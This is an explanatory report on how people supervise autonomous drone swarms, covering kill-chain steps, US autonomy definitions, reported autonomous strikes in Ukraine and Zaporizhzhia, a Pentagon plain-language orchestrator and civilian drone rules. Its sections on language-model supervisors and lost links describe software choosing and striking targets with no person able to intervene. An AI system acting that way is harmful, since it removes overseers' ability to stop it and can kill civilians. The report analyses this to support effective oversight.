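# Human oversight of autonomous drone swarms, and whether language-model supervisors remove it

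## What is a drone swarm, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A drone is an aircraft without a crew on board, and for most of the technology's history someone on the ground flew it. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cites an estimate that it takes up to 168 staff to keep one Predator, an American surveillance and strike drone, in the air for a day. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group rather than each aircraft. Armed forces want swarms for reconnaissance, strikes and overwhelming air defences. Civilian uses include mapping disaster areas, looking for missing people and fighting wildfires.

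The person's job changes with the number of drones they control. A pilot with one aircraft watches its camera and steers it, while someone directing a hundred sets a goal and some limits, and software works out the rest. That software now sometimes includes a large language model, which lets the person give orders in ordinary speech. Most of the argument about swarms is over how much the person still decides, and people on all sides use the key terms loosely.

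### When many drones make a swarm

Experts don't agree on the definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's working definition is several robots that coordinate their actions to achieve a shared goal. They found that some specialists would accept two robots as a swarm, while others wanted at least 40. A report in the security news outlet The Cipher Brief puts the minimum at three. An essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks uses a stricter definition, which covers only groups that adapt in real time with no central controller or leader drone. That would exclude many of the designs engineers now build.

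A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones in Operation Spider's Web, and President Zelensky said that a corresponding number of operators took part, according to NDTV's *What Went Behind Ukraine's Mega Drone Attack* (2025). Those drones were piloted separately, so they were not a swarm. The 1,218 drones in the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm either, because an external computer commanded each one and they decided nothing among themselves. The massed drones that Russia sends against Ukraine also do not qualify, according to CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst*.

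A much smaller group of drones can better fit the term "swarm". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukraine had begun to use AI-powered swarms in combat, and that its units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. But Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components existed but had not yet been combined into a full swarm.

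### Three ways to coordinate

In a centralised swarm, every drone reports to one controller, which gives each drone its task. For example, a mountain-rescue computer might divide a hillside into ten strips and send one drone to search each. If the computer fails, the search stops unless the designers have arranged for another controller to take over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that when the controller is one of the drones, command can pass to the surviving drone with the lowest tail number.

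In a hierarchical swarm, lead drones direct squads of other drones. Forty drones might fly as four squads of ten, with each lead drone receiving one instruction, such as "search the north slope", and dividing the ground among its nine followers.

Decentralised swarms have no controller. For example, one drone detects a warm spot and broadcasts it, its neighbours bid for the job, and the closest one with enough battery goes to look. War on the Rocks distinguishes this bargaining, by vote or auction, from emergent coordination, in which each drone reacts to the drones around it as birds do in a flock. Hungarian researchers have reported a 100-drone design that uses emergent coordination.

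The choice affects how large a swarm can grow. Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, simulated a fleet that gained two drones every round, each with a battery of 700 units. They assumed that each drone in a centralised fleet of N drones uses 10 + 5N units a round, because it must wait while all the others transmit. They assumed 10 + 3√N units for a hierarchical fleet, and 11 units, whatever the fleet's size, for a "holonic" one, where drones form teams and communicate only with their neighbours. The centralised fleet levelled off at 14 drones, the hierarchical one at 44 and the holonic one at 126.

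Those ceilings follow almost entirely from the assumptions. A fleet stops growing when two drones run out of battery every round, which happens when the number of drones times the energy used per round reaches 1,400. This gives limits of about 16, 46 and 127 drones. The figures therefore reflect assumed radio energy use and have no bearing on how many drones a person can follow. It is still believable that a single controller becomes a bottleneck as swarms grow, which pushes designers towards decentralisation.

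In a decentralised swarm, a commander broadcasts an order to the whole group and the drones work out how to carry it out. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that nobody can necessarily predict the drones' specific actions in advance. Giving each drone a fixed library of behaviours makes the swarm more predictable, but leaves it unable to adapt to situations the programmers did not foresee. People then control the swarm by setting limits on the task. When the US Air Force tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, the planners first asked for a flight plan for each aircraft. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners instead had to supply a "box", a volume of air for the swarm to stay inside.

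### A hundred drones over a valley

In a hypothetical mission, one operator has 100 small drones to search a valley of 100 square kilometres. In the unarmed version, a flood has cut the valley off, and the drones are ordered to find stranded people and get help to them. All the drones carry cameras and heat sensors, and 20 also carry a packet of medicine. In the armed version, those 20 carry explosive charges instead of medicine, and the order is to find and destroy the rocket launchers that fired from the valley that morning. Civilians live in the valley in both versions. A swarm of this size is plausible. Besides the Hungarian design, Sweden's armed forces have unveiled a programme, developed by the defence company Saab, to let soldiers control 100 drones at once.

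From search to strike the mission runs through six steps, a sequence that military writers call the kill chain.

The drones first have to *find* something, so they sweep the valley and flag whatever is warm or shaped like a vehicle. The operator draws the search area before launch and can redirect the sweep, but cannot watch 100 video feeds at once.

Next the software has to *identify* the object, as a person or a sheep, a launcher or a farm lorry. The operator can check every image, or set a confidence threshold and check only the images that pass it. Nobody sees the images that fall below the threshold, and in the flood one of them may show a survivor.

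The swarm then has to *track* the object, with one drone taking over from another as batteries run down. A person has little to do here except notice when the track has jumped from one lorry to another.

A person or software must decide whether to act. The operator can approve each medicine drop or attack individually, approve a batch together, or write a rule before launch for the software to apply.

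To *engage* is to carry out the decision. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a human chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm uses proximity and payload to pick which drone attacks. The operator can still call the drone back as long as the radio link holds.

Last, the drones *assess* the result by checking, for example, whether the medicine arrived or whether the burning vehicle was a launcher. A mistake can send a second drone at the wrong target or leave a family off the list of people who still need help.

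### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action, such as a strike, until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when no one can approve or stop the action after launch.

The American military uses a slightly different test and sorts weapons by who selects the target. Its definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An operator-supervised one does the same, but it is designed so that the operator can step in and end the engagement. The Congressional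 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop, and full autonomy to a human out of the loop. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The match is rough. The directive classes operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, not as an intermediate category. A semi-autonomous weapon also doesn't have to wait for a person at the moment of firing. The directive lets the machine find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon in, as long as a person decides which targets to engage. A "fire and forget" missile therefore counts as semi-autonomous,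 even if nobody can call it back after launch.

It is more accurate, then, to give a position for each step than one for the whole system. The armed mission might run like this:

| Step | Arrangement | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Drones sweep and flag vehicles; the operator can redirect them | On the loop |
| Identify | Software labels each vehicle; the operator can correct a label | On the loop |
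| Track | Drones follow and hand over; the operator can break off | On the loop |
| Decide | No attack starts until the operator approves the target | In the loop |
| Engage | The swarm sends a drone, which no one can recall in its final dive | Out of the loop for the dive |
| Assess | Drones film the site; the operator must confirm before any second strike | In the loop |

This swarm is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's test because a person selected each target. A small change in the settings would put the same aircraft in a different category. If the software attacks unless the operator vetoes it within 20 seconds, the weapon is operator-supervised. If the software may also attack when an enemy jams the radio, no person is left in the decision.

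Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described a person making the final decision on each engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* concludes from this case that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its technical capacity.

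The same analysis raises a harder case that swarms make likely. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as any tank of a given model. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the swarm arrives. The formation the operator selected no longer exists, so the software would have to decide whether each tank it finds had belonged to that formation. The directive does not say how tightly bounded a target group must be, so it is an open question whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one.

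### Where a language model fits

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write piece by piece, predicting what should come next. Developers train it further to follow instructions. Plans, computer code and commands to other programs are also text, so the model can turn "check the farms along the river first" into a list of search areas, assign drones to each, and send the list to the flight software. Other programs keep the drones flying and a safe distance apart.

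In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Simpler orders worked, such as going to an area, looking for red things and forming a protective boundary around them, but only after a programmer had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". A language model can supply such definitions itself, which is convenient, but its interpretation of a vague order then replaces a definition that a person once had to write.

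A language model can help with planning before launch, run on board a drone, or write up the results. It matters most for oversight when it sits between the operator and the swarm. A *language-model supervisor* is a large language model in that position that interprets orders, plans, assigns tasks, monitors progress or reports back. The broader term *orchestrator* covers any software that turns a commander's stated intent into coordinated tasks for many unmanned vehicles, whether or not it uses a language model.

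One example is the disaster-response design by Sadik and colleagues. The operator assigns a task, such as locating victims. The model-based system interprets the task and checks battery levels, radio quality, swarm size and computing load. It then chooses centralised, hierarchical or holonic control and sends the commands. For a search, it recommends centralised control if the swarm is small and radio contact is good, and holonic control if the swarm is large and contact is poor. If conditions worsen in flight, the model reorganises the swarm and informs the operator. The operator therefore sets the goal but is at most on the loop when the system reorganises the swarm.

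That example involves no weapons. In the armed valley, the same arrangement would be hard to fit into the Pentagon's categories, which depend on who selects the target. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall. A model that reads 40 reports and shows the operator three has not formally selected a target, but the operator can choose only among those three.

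### Effective and nominal oversight

A procedure can put a person in the loop without giving them the ability to affect what happens. Oversight is *effective* when the person has the information, time and power to change the outcome, and *nominal* when the person formally approves or watches but could not realistically change it.

An operator can lack any one of the three while having the other two. An operator who sees a cropped picture of a vehicle labeled "launcher, high confidence", but not the house next to it, lacks information, even if there is plenty of time before the strike. If each of the 100 drones flags one object every ten minutes, 600 images arrive each hour, or one every six seconds, which leaves little time to check each one. An operator who spots the mistake after jamming has cut the link has no power to act on it.

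The American directive requires something close to all three. The interface must give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the directive defines operator-supervised weapons by the operator's ability to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But these requirements apply to the design, and a weapon can meet them on a test range and still leave a tired operator only six seconds to intervene in combat.

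Diplomats and campaigners more often speak of *meaningful human control*, the standard that people must understand and be able to direct the use of force. Its exact content is disputed, and swarms were already a known difficulty in 2016, when the chair of a United Nations meeting of experts recorded that with swarms it would be "unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service explains as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, without any need for manual control. A commander who chose the area, the time and the type of target might meet the US standard before any drone took off, but it is much more doubtful that the same commander would have meaningful control over the swarm's fifteenth strike.

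Whether the operator is in the loop or on it therefore does not by itself determine whether oversight is effective. In the flooded valley, the swarm might send medicine without asking anyone, but the operator sees each delivery on a map, with the picture that prompted it, and has four minutes of flight time to turn the drone around. In the armed valley, the operator might have to press a button before every strike, but with only one sentence from the model to go on and ten seconds before the launcher is gone.

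## How do armed forces supervise drone swarms today?

Armed forces readily announce how many drones one person can direct, but they say less about what that person approves and very little about what the drones do when the radio link fails. Ukraine's combat swarms have from three to about 25 drones, and Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm the target. But in two attacks, a Ukrainian one near Bakhmut and a Russian one on the city of Zaporizhzhia, the drones had no link to anyone when they selected their targets, according to Ukrainian accounts.

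### Small groups at the Ukrainian front

Ukraine wants each operator to run several drones, largely because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, now assigns a single pilot to a raid of five bomber drones.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the clearest official account of group control, describes cargo delivery. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans a route for every drone so that none collide. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission. The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion among the first to use the system regularly, doubled their deliveries within a month.

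The ministry does not say how many drones a group contains, but the manual stage must limit the number. If each delivery takes three minutes of hand-flying, ten drones take half an hour of the operator's time and must arrive one after another. The ministry also credits "secure communications" with keeping the drones on course under jamming, so the system depends on a link. The ministry does not explain what happens if that link fails.

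Software from the company Swarmer leaves more decisions to the drones. Artem Veselov describes its Styx system in *Drone Swarms* (2026), an essay for the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi. The operator defines the mission and the target area, and the drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, change routes, make up for losses and coordinate parts of the attack "without a separate human command for every decision". Veselov regards this as real swarm behaviour, but on a small scale. He mentions groups of three, eight or even 25, and thinks neither side is close to coordinating hundreds.

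His description leaves open whether the operator looks at each target before a drone dives on it or only sets the area where the drones may attack. Ukraine's rules suggest the former, because the Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. But the same article notes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. A requirement to verify doesn't by itself specify how clear the image must be, how long the person should have to check it, or whether one confirmation can cover several drones.

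The rule may not last in its present form. As defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said in a television interview that the next step would be cheap drones that search for and destroy targets, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. After leaving office, he said Ukrainian forces were already testing in Russian-annexed Crimea systems that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The tests seem to conflict with the ministry's rule, unless a person still confirms each target or the ministry exempts tests.

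### Why jamming rewards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs two radio signals, one carrying video to the pilot and one carrying commands back. A jammer blocks both with radio noise. Jamming tends to work best near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot and close to the enemy's equipment. A drone that can finish the flight without either signal may still hit its target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation alone makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed.

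With target recognition, the software identifies a vehicle in the video, the operator selects it, and the drone locks on and flies the rest of the way alone. According to CSIS, better software has increased the recognition range from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. The longer range gives more protection against jamming, but the operator's last decision can come 25 seconds earlier. A family car may pull up beside the target in that time, and nobody can call the drone off if the link is lost.

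According to Meduza, both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only in this last stage, after an operator has chosen the target. A drone that also chooses the target needs no link at any point and can fly in radio silence, which makes it harder to detect.

Both armies also avoid that step, despite jamming, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed until impact. But each drone generally needs its own pilot, so this doesn't help an army that is short of pilots.

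Swarms make a lost link harder to deal with. An operator can step in when a single drone gets into trouble, but intervening in a swarm "becomes impossible", according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence technology. It argues that designers must therefore plan beforehand how the drones will handle lost communication, navigation errors and faulty payloads. "Impossible" seems too strong for three drones whose operator can still order them all home, though it is closer to the truth for 25 drones under jamming.

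When a drone loses contact, the most important human decision is the setting someone chose before launch. The drone might turn back, circle, continue to a target that a person has already confirmed, or look for a target of its own. Only the last option leaves the choice of target to the drone. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) similarly argues that once jamming cuts the link, only what people entered before launch still counts for legal responsibility.

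### The test near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian attack became public in June 2026, about two years after it reportedly happened. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

In Kokhanovskyy's account, a military unit sent out ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. The unit had programmed them to fly to a chosen section of the front, three to five kilometres away, and then search for targets and attack them, which headlines called "Terminator mode". The drones sent back no video and could not receive orders. "Everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by Glavnoe.in.ua, a Ukrainian news site. People later flew piloted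 drones over the area to check the result, which he gave as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

People therefore chose only the place, the time and the instruction. Once the drones began to search, the operators were out of the loop, and no one could have called off an attack on a soldier who was trying to surrender.

The story depends entirely on the account of the supplier, Kokhanovskyy, who told the magazine that he was not at the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv has not confirmed the story and probably never will. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that drones have killed soldiers in this way. He also has a commercial interest, since he makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules.

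Better evidence would be hard to get even if every detail is true, because drones without a data link leave no video feed or operator log (Small Wars Journal). The piloted drones could film bodies and a wrecked truck, but the footage would not show what the software had recognised or rule out that something else had hit them. Retellings have also become more definite than the original account, which included "a couple of soldiers" among the targets hit. In the essay by Castellanos-Jankiewicz, this became "at least two combatants" killed.

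Kokhanovskyy's quoted remarks do not show that the ten drones coordinated, though several outlets call them a swarm. They may have searched for targets separately in the same area. They also may not have been the first. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used attack drones that needed no link to an operator, although it did not establish that those drones had killed anyone.

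Kokhanovskyy said the military "never implemented it more widely". One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test had shown the military value of keeping a person in the loop. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, which fits that reading, but nobody has said how many targets there were to find. Ukraine's ban on autonomous targeting would explain the decision not to use it more widely equally well. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the same press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

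### The 64-drone interceptor battery

Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a person only at the last step, according to a separate article in Small Wars Journal. Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight, already account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills, and with help from AI their success rate reaches 95% in some cases, UNITED24 Media reports. A mistake usually matters less than in a ground attack because the intended target has no crew, but software could still mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone, and falling debris could hurt people on the ground.

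It is not yet clear how much human control the last step, an operator's confirmation of each target, would provide. If one operator spent five seconds on each of 64 targets, confirming them all would take five minutes and 20 seconds. In that time a propeller-driven Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers, covers about 16 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour. Russia's newer jet-powered models would leave even less time. The operator would soon want to approve targets in batches, or to let the battery fire by default and keep only a veto. Batch approval would keep the operator formally in the loop but with less attention for each target, while keeping only a veto would move the operator onto the loop. The public descriptions do not specify how many people would run the battery, or what it would do without a link.

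### Russia: mass raids and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

The drones that Russia launches in mass attacks are not a swarm, so nobody has to supervise them as a group. They mostly follow routes assigned before take-off, and Veselov finds no public evidence that they negotiate over targets or reorganise an attack in flight.

Russia is now trying both to strengthen the link between drone and operator and to do without it. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russian long-range drones have begun to carry cameras and mesh networks, in which each aircraft passes on the others' signals, and how Russia uses them for precision strikes on Kyiv. Such a relay can keep a distant operator involved for longer. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russia did without the link in Zaporizhzhia.

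On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city. One exploded nearby and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. It was a Molniya, a cheap attack drone that resembles a model aeroplane. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, who called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

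Several findings suggest that the drones were autonomous. Investigators found video cameras on them but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the chipmaker Nvidia sells for robotics and machine vision at a few hundred dollars. The data on it was unencrypted, and experts found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that listed the kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

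The investigators reconstructed the flight from this evidence. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. The software was supposed to find a final target there, such as a propane tank, as the drone approached. Before it could, the drone failed to steer around a building near the station and blew up.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the Bakhmut test, but it has gaps. Reporters from The New York Times saw the wreckage of two drones from the attack and photographed the computers, which Nvidia identified from the pictures. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The only accounts of what the code contained come from Ukrainian experts and officials, whose country is a party to the war. The missing antennas are the strongest part of the case, because nobody could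 have steered the drone or called it off without a receiver. Radio silence alone would be weaker evidence, since a drone can receive commands without transmitting.

It is less clear how much the software decided. A person picked the petrol station, and the software only had to choose an object within it, a narrower choice than the Bakhmut drones reportedly had. The three people died because the software could not get past a building, not because it mistook them for a target. A pilot with a working video link might have flown around the building or broken off the attack.

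A human pilot does not guarantee restraint, though. Moroziuk describes pilots using small drones near the front line to stalk civilians on their way to work. Humans also chose to attack a city petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Who should be held responsible for the deaths is a separate and harder question.

As far as the published accounts show, neither this attack nor the one near Bakhmut involved a language model; the software they describe recognises objects in images. If the six drones exchanged no signals, they were probably not a swarm either. We can therefore learn about lost links and target recognition from the two best-known cases of drones attacking with nobody in the loop, but almost nothing about how a person supervises a coordinated group.

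According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance hit Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones that hit Kyiv may not have done this, since autonomous guidance may only mean navigating without satellites.

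### The United States: plain-language command

American forces use AI to detect, identify and rank possible targets, but a person makes the final decision to attack, according to Small Wars Journal. Their largest public effort to let one person direct many machines is still in development.

The Pentagon opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026, with up to $100 million in awards and an entry deadline of 25 January. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, set out the requirements in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The orchestrator must accept orders by voice, text or touch and work with vehicles from any manufacturer. Companies compete in increasingly difficult sprints, and those that fail one drop out.

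Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the sponsors, said that people should be able to give commands in plain language specifying effects, constraints, timing and priorities. For the armed search of the valley, the effect might be "find the launchers", the constraint "stay 500 metres from the school", the timing "before dark" and the priority "the east bank first". A language model is an obvious tool for turning these phrases into tasks, although the announcement doesn't require one. If the software omits the school constraint, the operator has to notice before the drones reach the school.

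Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This covers information, one of the three conditions for effective oversight, but does not require a person to approve every strike. Donovan also wanted to act at "increased speed and tempo", which leaves less time to reach that understanding. His two aims are compatible only if the software can explain its actions very quickly and accurately, or if the person makes fewer, broader decisions.

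The Defense Innovation Unit did not specify in the announcement how many vehicles one person should direct, which decisions need approval, or what the vehicles should do when they lose contact. A contractor's unpublished requirements may well cover all this.

On 19 November the Pentagon announced progress on software with which one operator can direct a mixed fleet "across multiple domains", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It had not published any results by then, and they will become public when the challenge ends. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps to lead the Pentagon's drone effort, said that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and cuts the operator's workload. That helps oversight if the software takes over route planning and gives the operator more time to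 look at targets, but it weakens oversight if the operator stops looking at targets, which is the most important part of the job.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also wants a single headquarters for its drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command, led by a four-star officer. Hegseth set up a team called Project Agincourt to build the command within a year.

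*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

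The memo also required Project Agincourt to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. This may matter more for oversight than the change of headquarters. The services' drone efforts are now scattered, and a dedicated career could give swarm operators common training and a common standard for when to trust the software. The command's approved mission concerns building cheap unmanned systems quickly and at scale, and "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The parts of the memo that Vincent quotes do not mention supervision.

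### China and Israel

The highest ratio of drones to operators comes from China, where state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier had controlled a swarm of more than 200 drones in a test by a military university. That is at least eight times the largest Ukrainian group, but the organisers of a test choose the weather, the targets and the amount of jamming, and they can repeat a flight that goes wrong. China has not fought a war since 1979, so the ratio is untested in combat. "Controlled" may also mean only that the soldier launched the swarm and gave it a task, not that one person could review what 200 drones proposed to attack.

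In May 2021, the Israeli army used a swarm of small drones over Gaza to locate, identify and strike Hamas fighters. New Scientist reported it as the first use of a drone swarm in war. Israel has released little about how many drones each operator directed, what the operators approved or how the drones behaved when they had no link to their operators, so the case can't be used to estimate how many drones one person can supervise. Israel's better-known military AI, the Lavender system, produced lists of people to target and did not direct drones.

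## How are civilian drone swarms supervised?

Some civilian pilots can oversee more drones than the 200 per soldier reported in China. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, lets Sky Elements, a Texas light-show company, use one pilot for up to 1,000 drones under a *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026). A pilot of delivery drones in Texas oversees at most ten at a time, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The light-show pilot can oversee a hundred times as many because the company plans every movement before take-off, so the pilot has little to decide during the flight except whether to stop the show.

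Drone light shows and delivery fleets are the best public evidence of how one person supervises many aircraft, because the rules are written down and, in one case, federal investigators have explained what went wrong. Neither is a swarm in the strict sense, and the drones in a delivery fleet make separate trips.

### One pilot per drone, with exceptions

Part 107, the American rules for small drones, doesn't let anyone act as pilot or visual observer for more than one drone at a time without a waiver from the FAA. Each waiver covers a particular operation, down to the model of drone and the control software, and the company that holds it cannot transfer it. The 1,000-drone figure is therefore a limit for one company's shows, and there is no general American ratio of drones to pilots.

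The FAA has proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flight beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. They are not yet in force, so companies that fly this way still need individual permissions. Congress told the agency to publish a proposal by September 2024 and to finish the rule within 16 months of publication. The proposal came out on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, and the FAA then missed the 7 December 2026 deadline for the final rule, as Ryan reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). On 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July.

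Part 108 as proposed would not set a general ratio either. According to the *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. The rule would, however, change who supervises. Larger or riskier operations would need a flight coordinator, who oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary, and an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the safety of the whole operation. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. That makes sense if the job involves almost no flying, but it could matter in the rare case when someone has to take manual control of a drone.

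Under one disputed provision, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. A flight coordinator several miles away can't see nearby aircraft directly, so if a small plane sends no signal and the drone has no sensor that can detect it, the coordinator won't know to intervene. Congress's auditors have also found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will avoid collisions (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

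The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes between automatic and autonomous drones. An automatic drone flies a route that the operator defined beforehand, and the remote pilot must take control if something happens that the drone wasn't programmed to handle. An autonomous drone is supposed to handle such events itself. EASA allows automatic drones in all categories of operation but bars autonomous ones from the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. Autonomous drones can fly in the "specific" category, where the national authority assesses the risks of each operation and must consider, among other things, the number of drones per pilot.

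By this test, a light show is automatic no matter how many drones it uses. A rescue swarm that divides up the search itself probably counts as autonomous. The duty to take control is easiest to understand with one drone, since nobody can fly 500 by hand. The pilot of a large fleet can only give one command to all the drones or help them one at a time, which works only if few need help.

### What the person decides

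The four main civilian uses divide the work roughly as follows.

| Use | The person decides | The software handles | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light show | Site, direction and final plan; whether to launch or stop | Every movement in the show | Hold, return or land; cut the motors outside the boundary |
| Delivery | Whether conditions are safe; when to step in | Routes, spacing and routine flights | Return, or land somewhere clear |
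| Crop spraying | Field boundary, chemical, dose and acceptable wind | Flying the rows and releasing the spray | Stop spraying, then hover or land |
| Search and rescue | Search area, priorities and which sightings to act on | Sweeping the area and flagging possible people | Return or land, leaving ground unsearched |

In a light show, the pilot's main decisions come before the flight. Sky Elements' waiver requires one visual observer for every 500 drones and a second certified pilot, who must agree to the show plan and sign the checklist. Two invisible boundaries, or geofences, surround the flight area. A drone that crosses the inner one must return home or land. If it reaches the outer one, its motors must shut off, and it drops into a zone that staff keep free of spectators.

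The waiver also sets conditions for stopping the show. If five or more drones behave abnormally, not counting those carrying out an intended emergency response, the pilot must hold the show and land the drones. The pilot must land them immediately if three drones hit the outer geofence or there is a single fire. Such thresholds help because the pilot doesn't have to decide under pressure whether a problem is serious enough to stop.

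The pilot and observers must also be able to determine the position, altitude and direction of each drone relative to people, property and other aircraft. This condition seems much harder to meet, because two observers cannot follow 1,000 drones by eye. In practice, the crew has to watch the formation and rely on the control station, which must display data for each drone and raise an alarm when one leaves its area or loses its link. The crew can then notice a drone that the software flags as faulty, but may not notice when the whole plan is wrong.

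Delivery pilots each supervise fewer drones but deal with more unexpected events. Trevor Wischnewsky, the pilot in the MIT Technology Review article, monitors flights for the delivery company Flytrex from an operations centre near Dallas and does not normally fly the drones himself. When the wind picked up seconds after one take-off, he brought the drone back. According to Newsroom America, Flytrex requires its pilots to have an FAA drone certificate and complete a weeks-long training course so that they are ready to take over. The limit of ten drones describes Wischnewsky's busiest periods and is not a published FAA ratio.

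The companies' systems share drone positions automatically, so the pilot doesn't have to track competitors' fleets and keep his drones clear of them by himself. In a company announcement carried by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), Flytrex says this arrangement now covers nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month.

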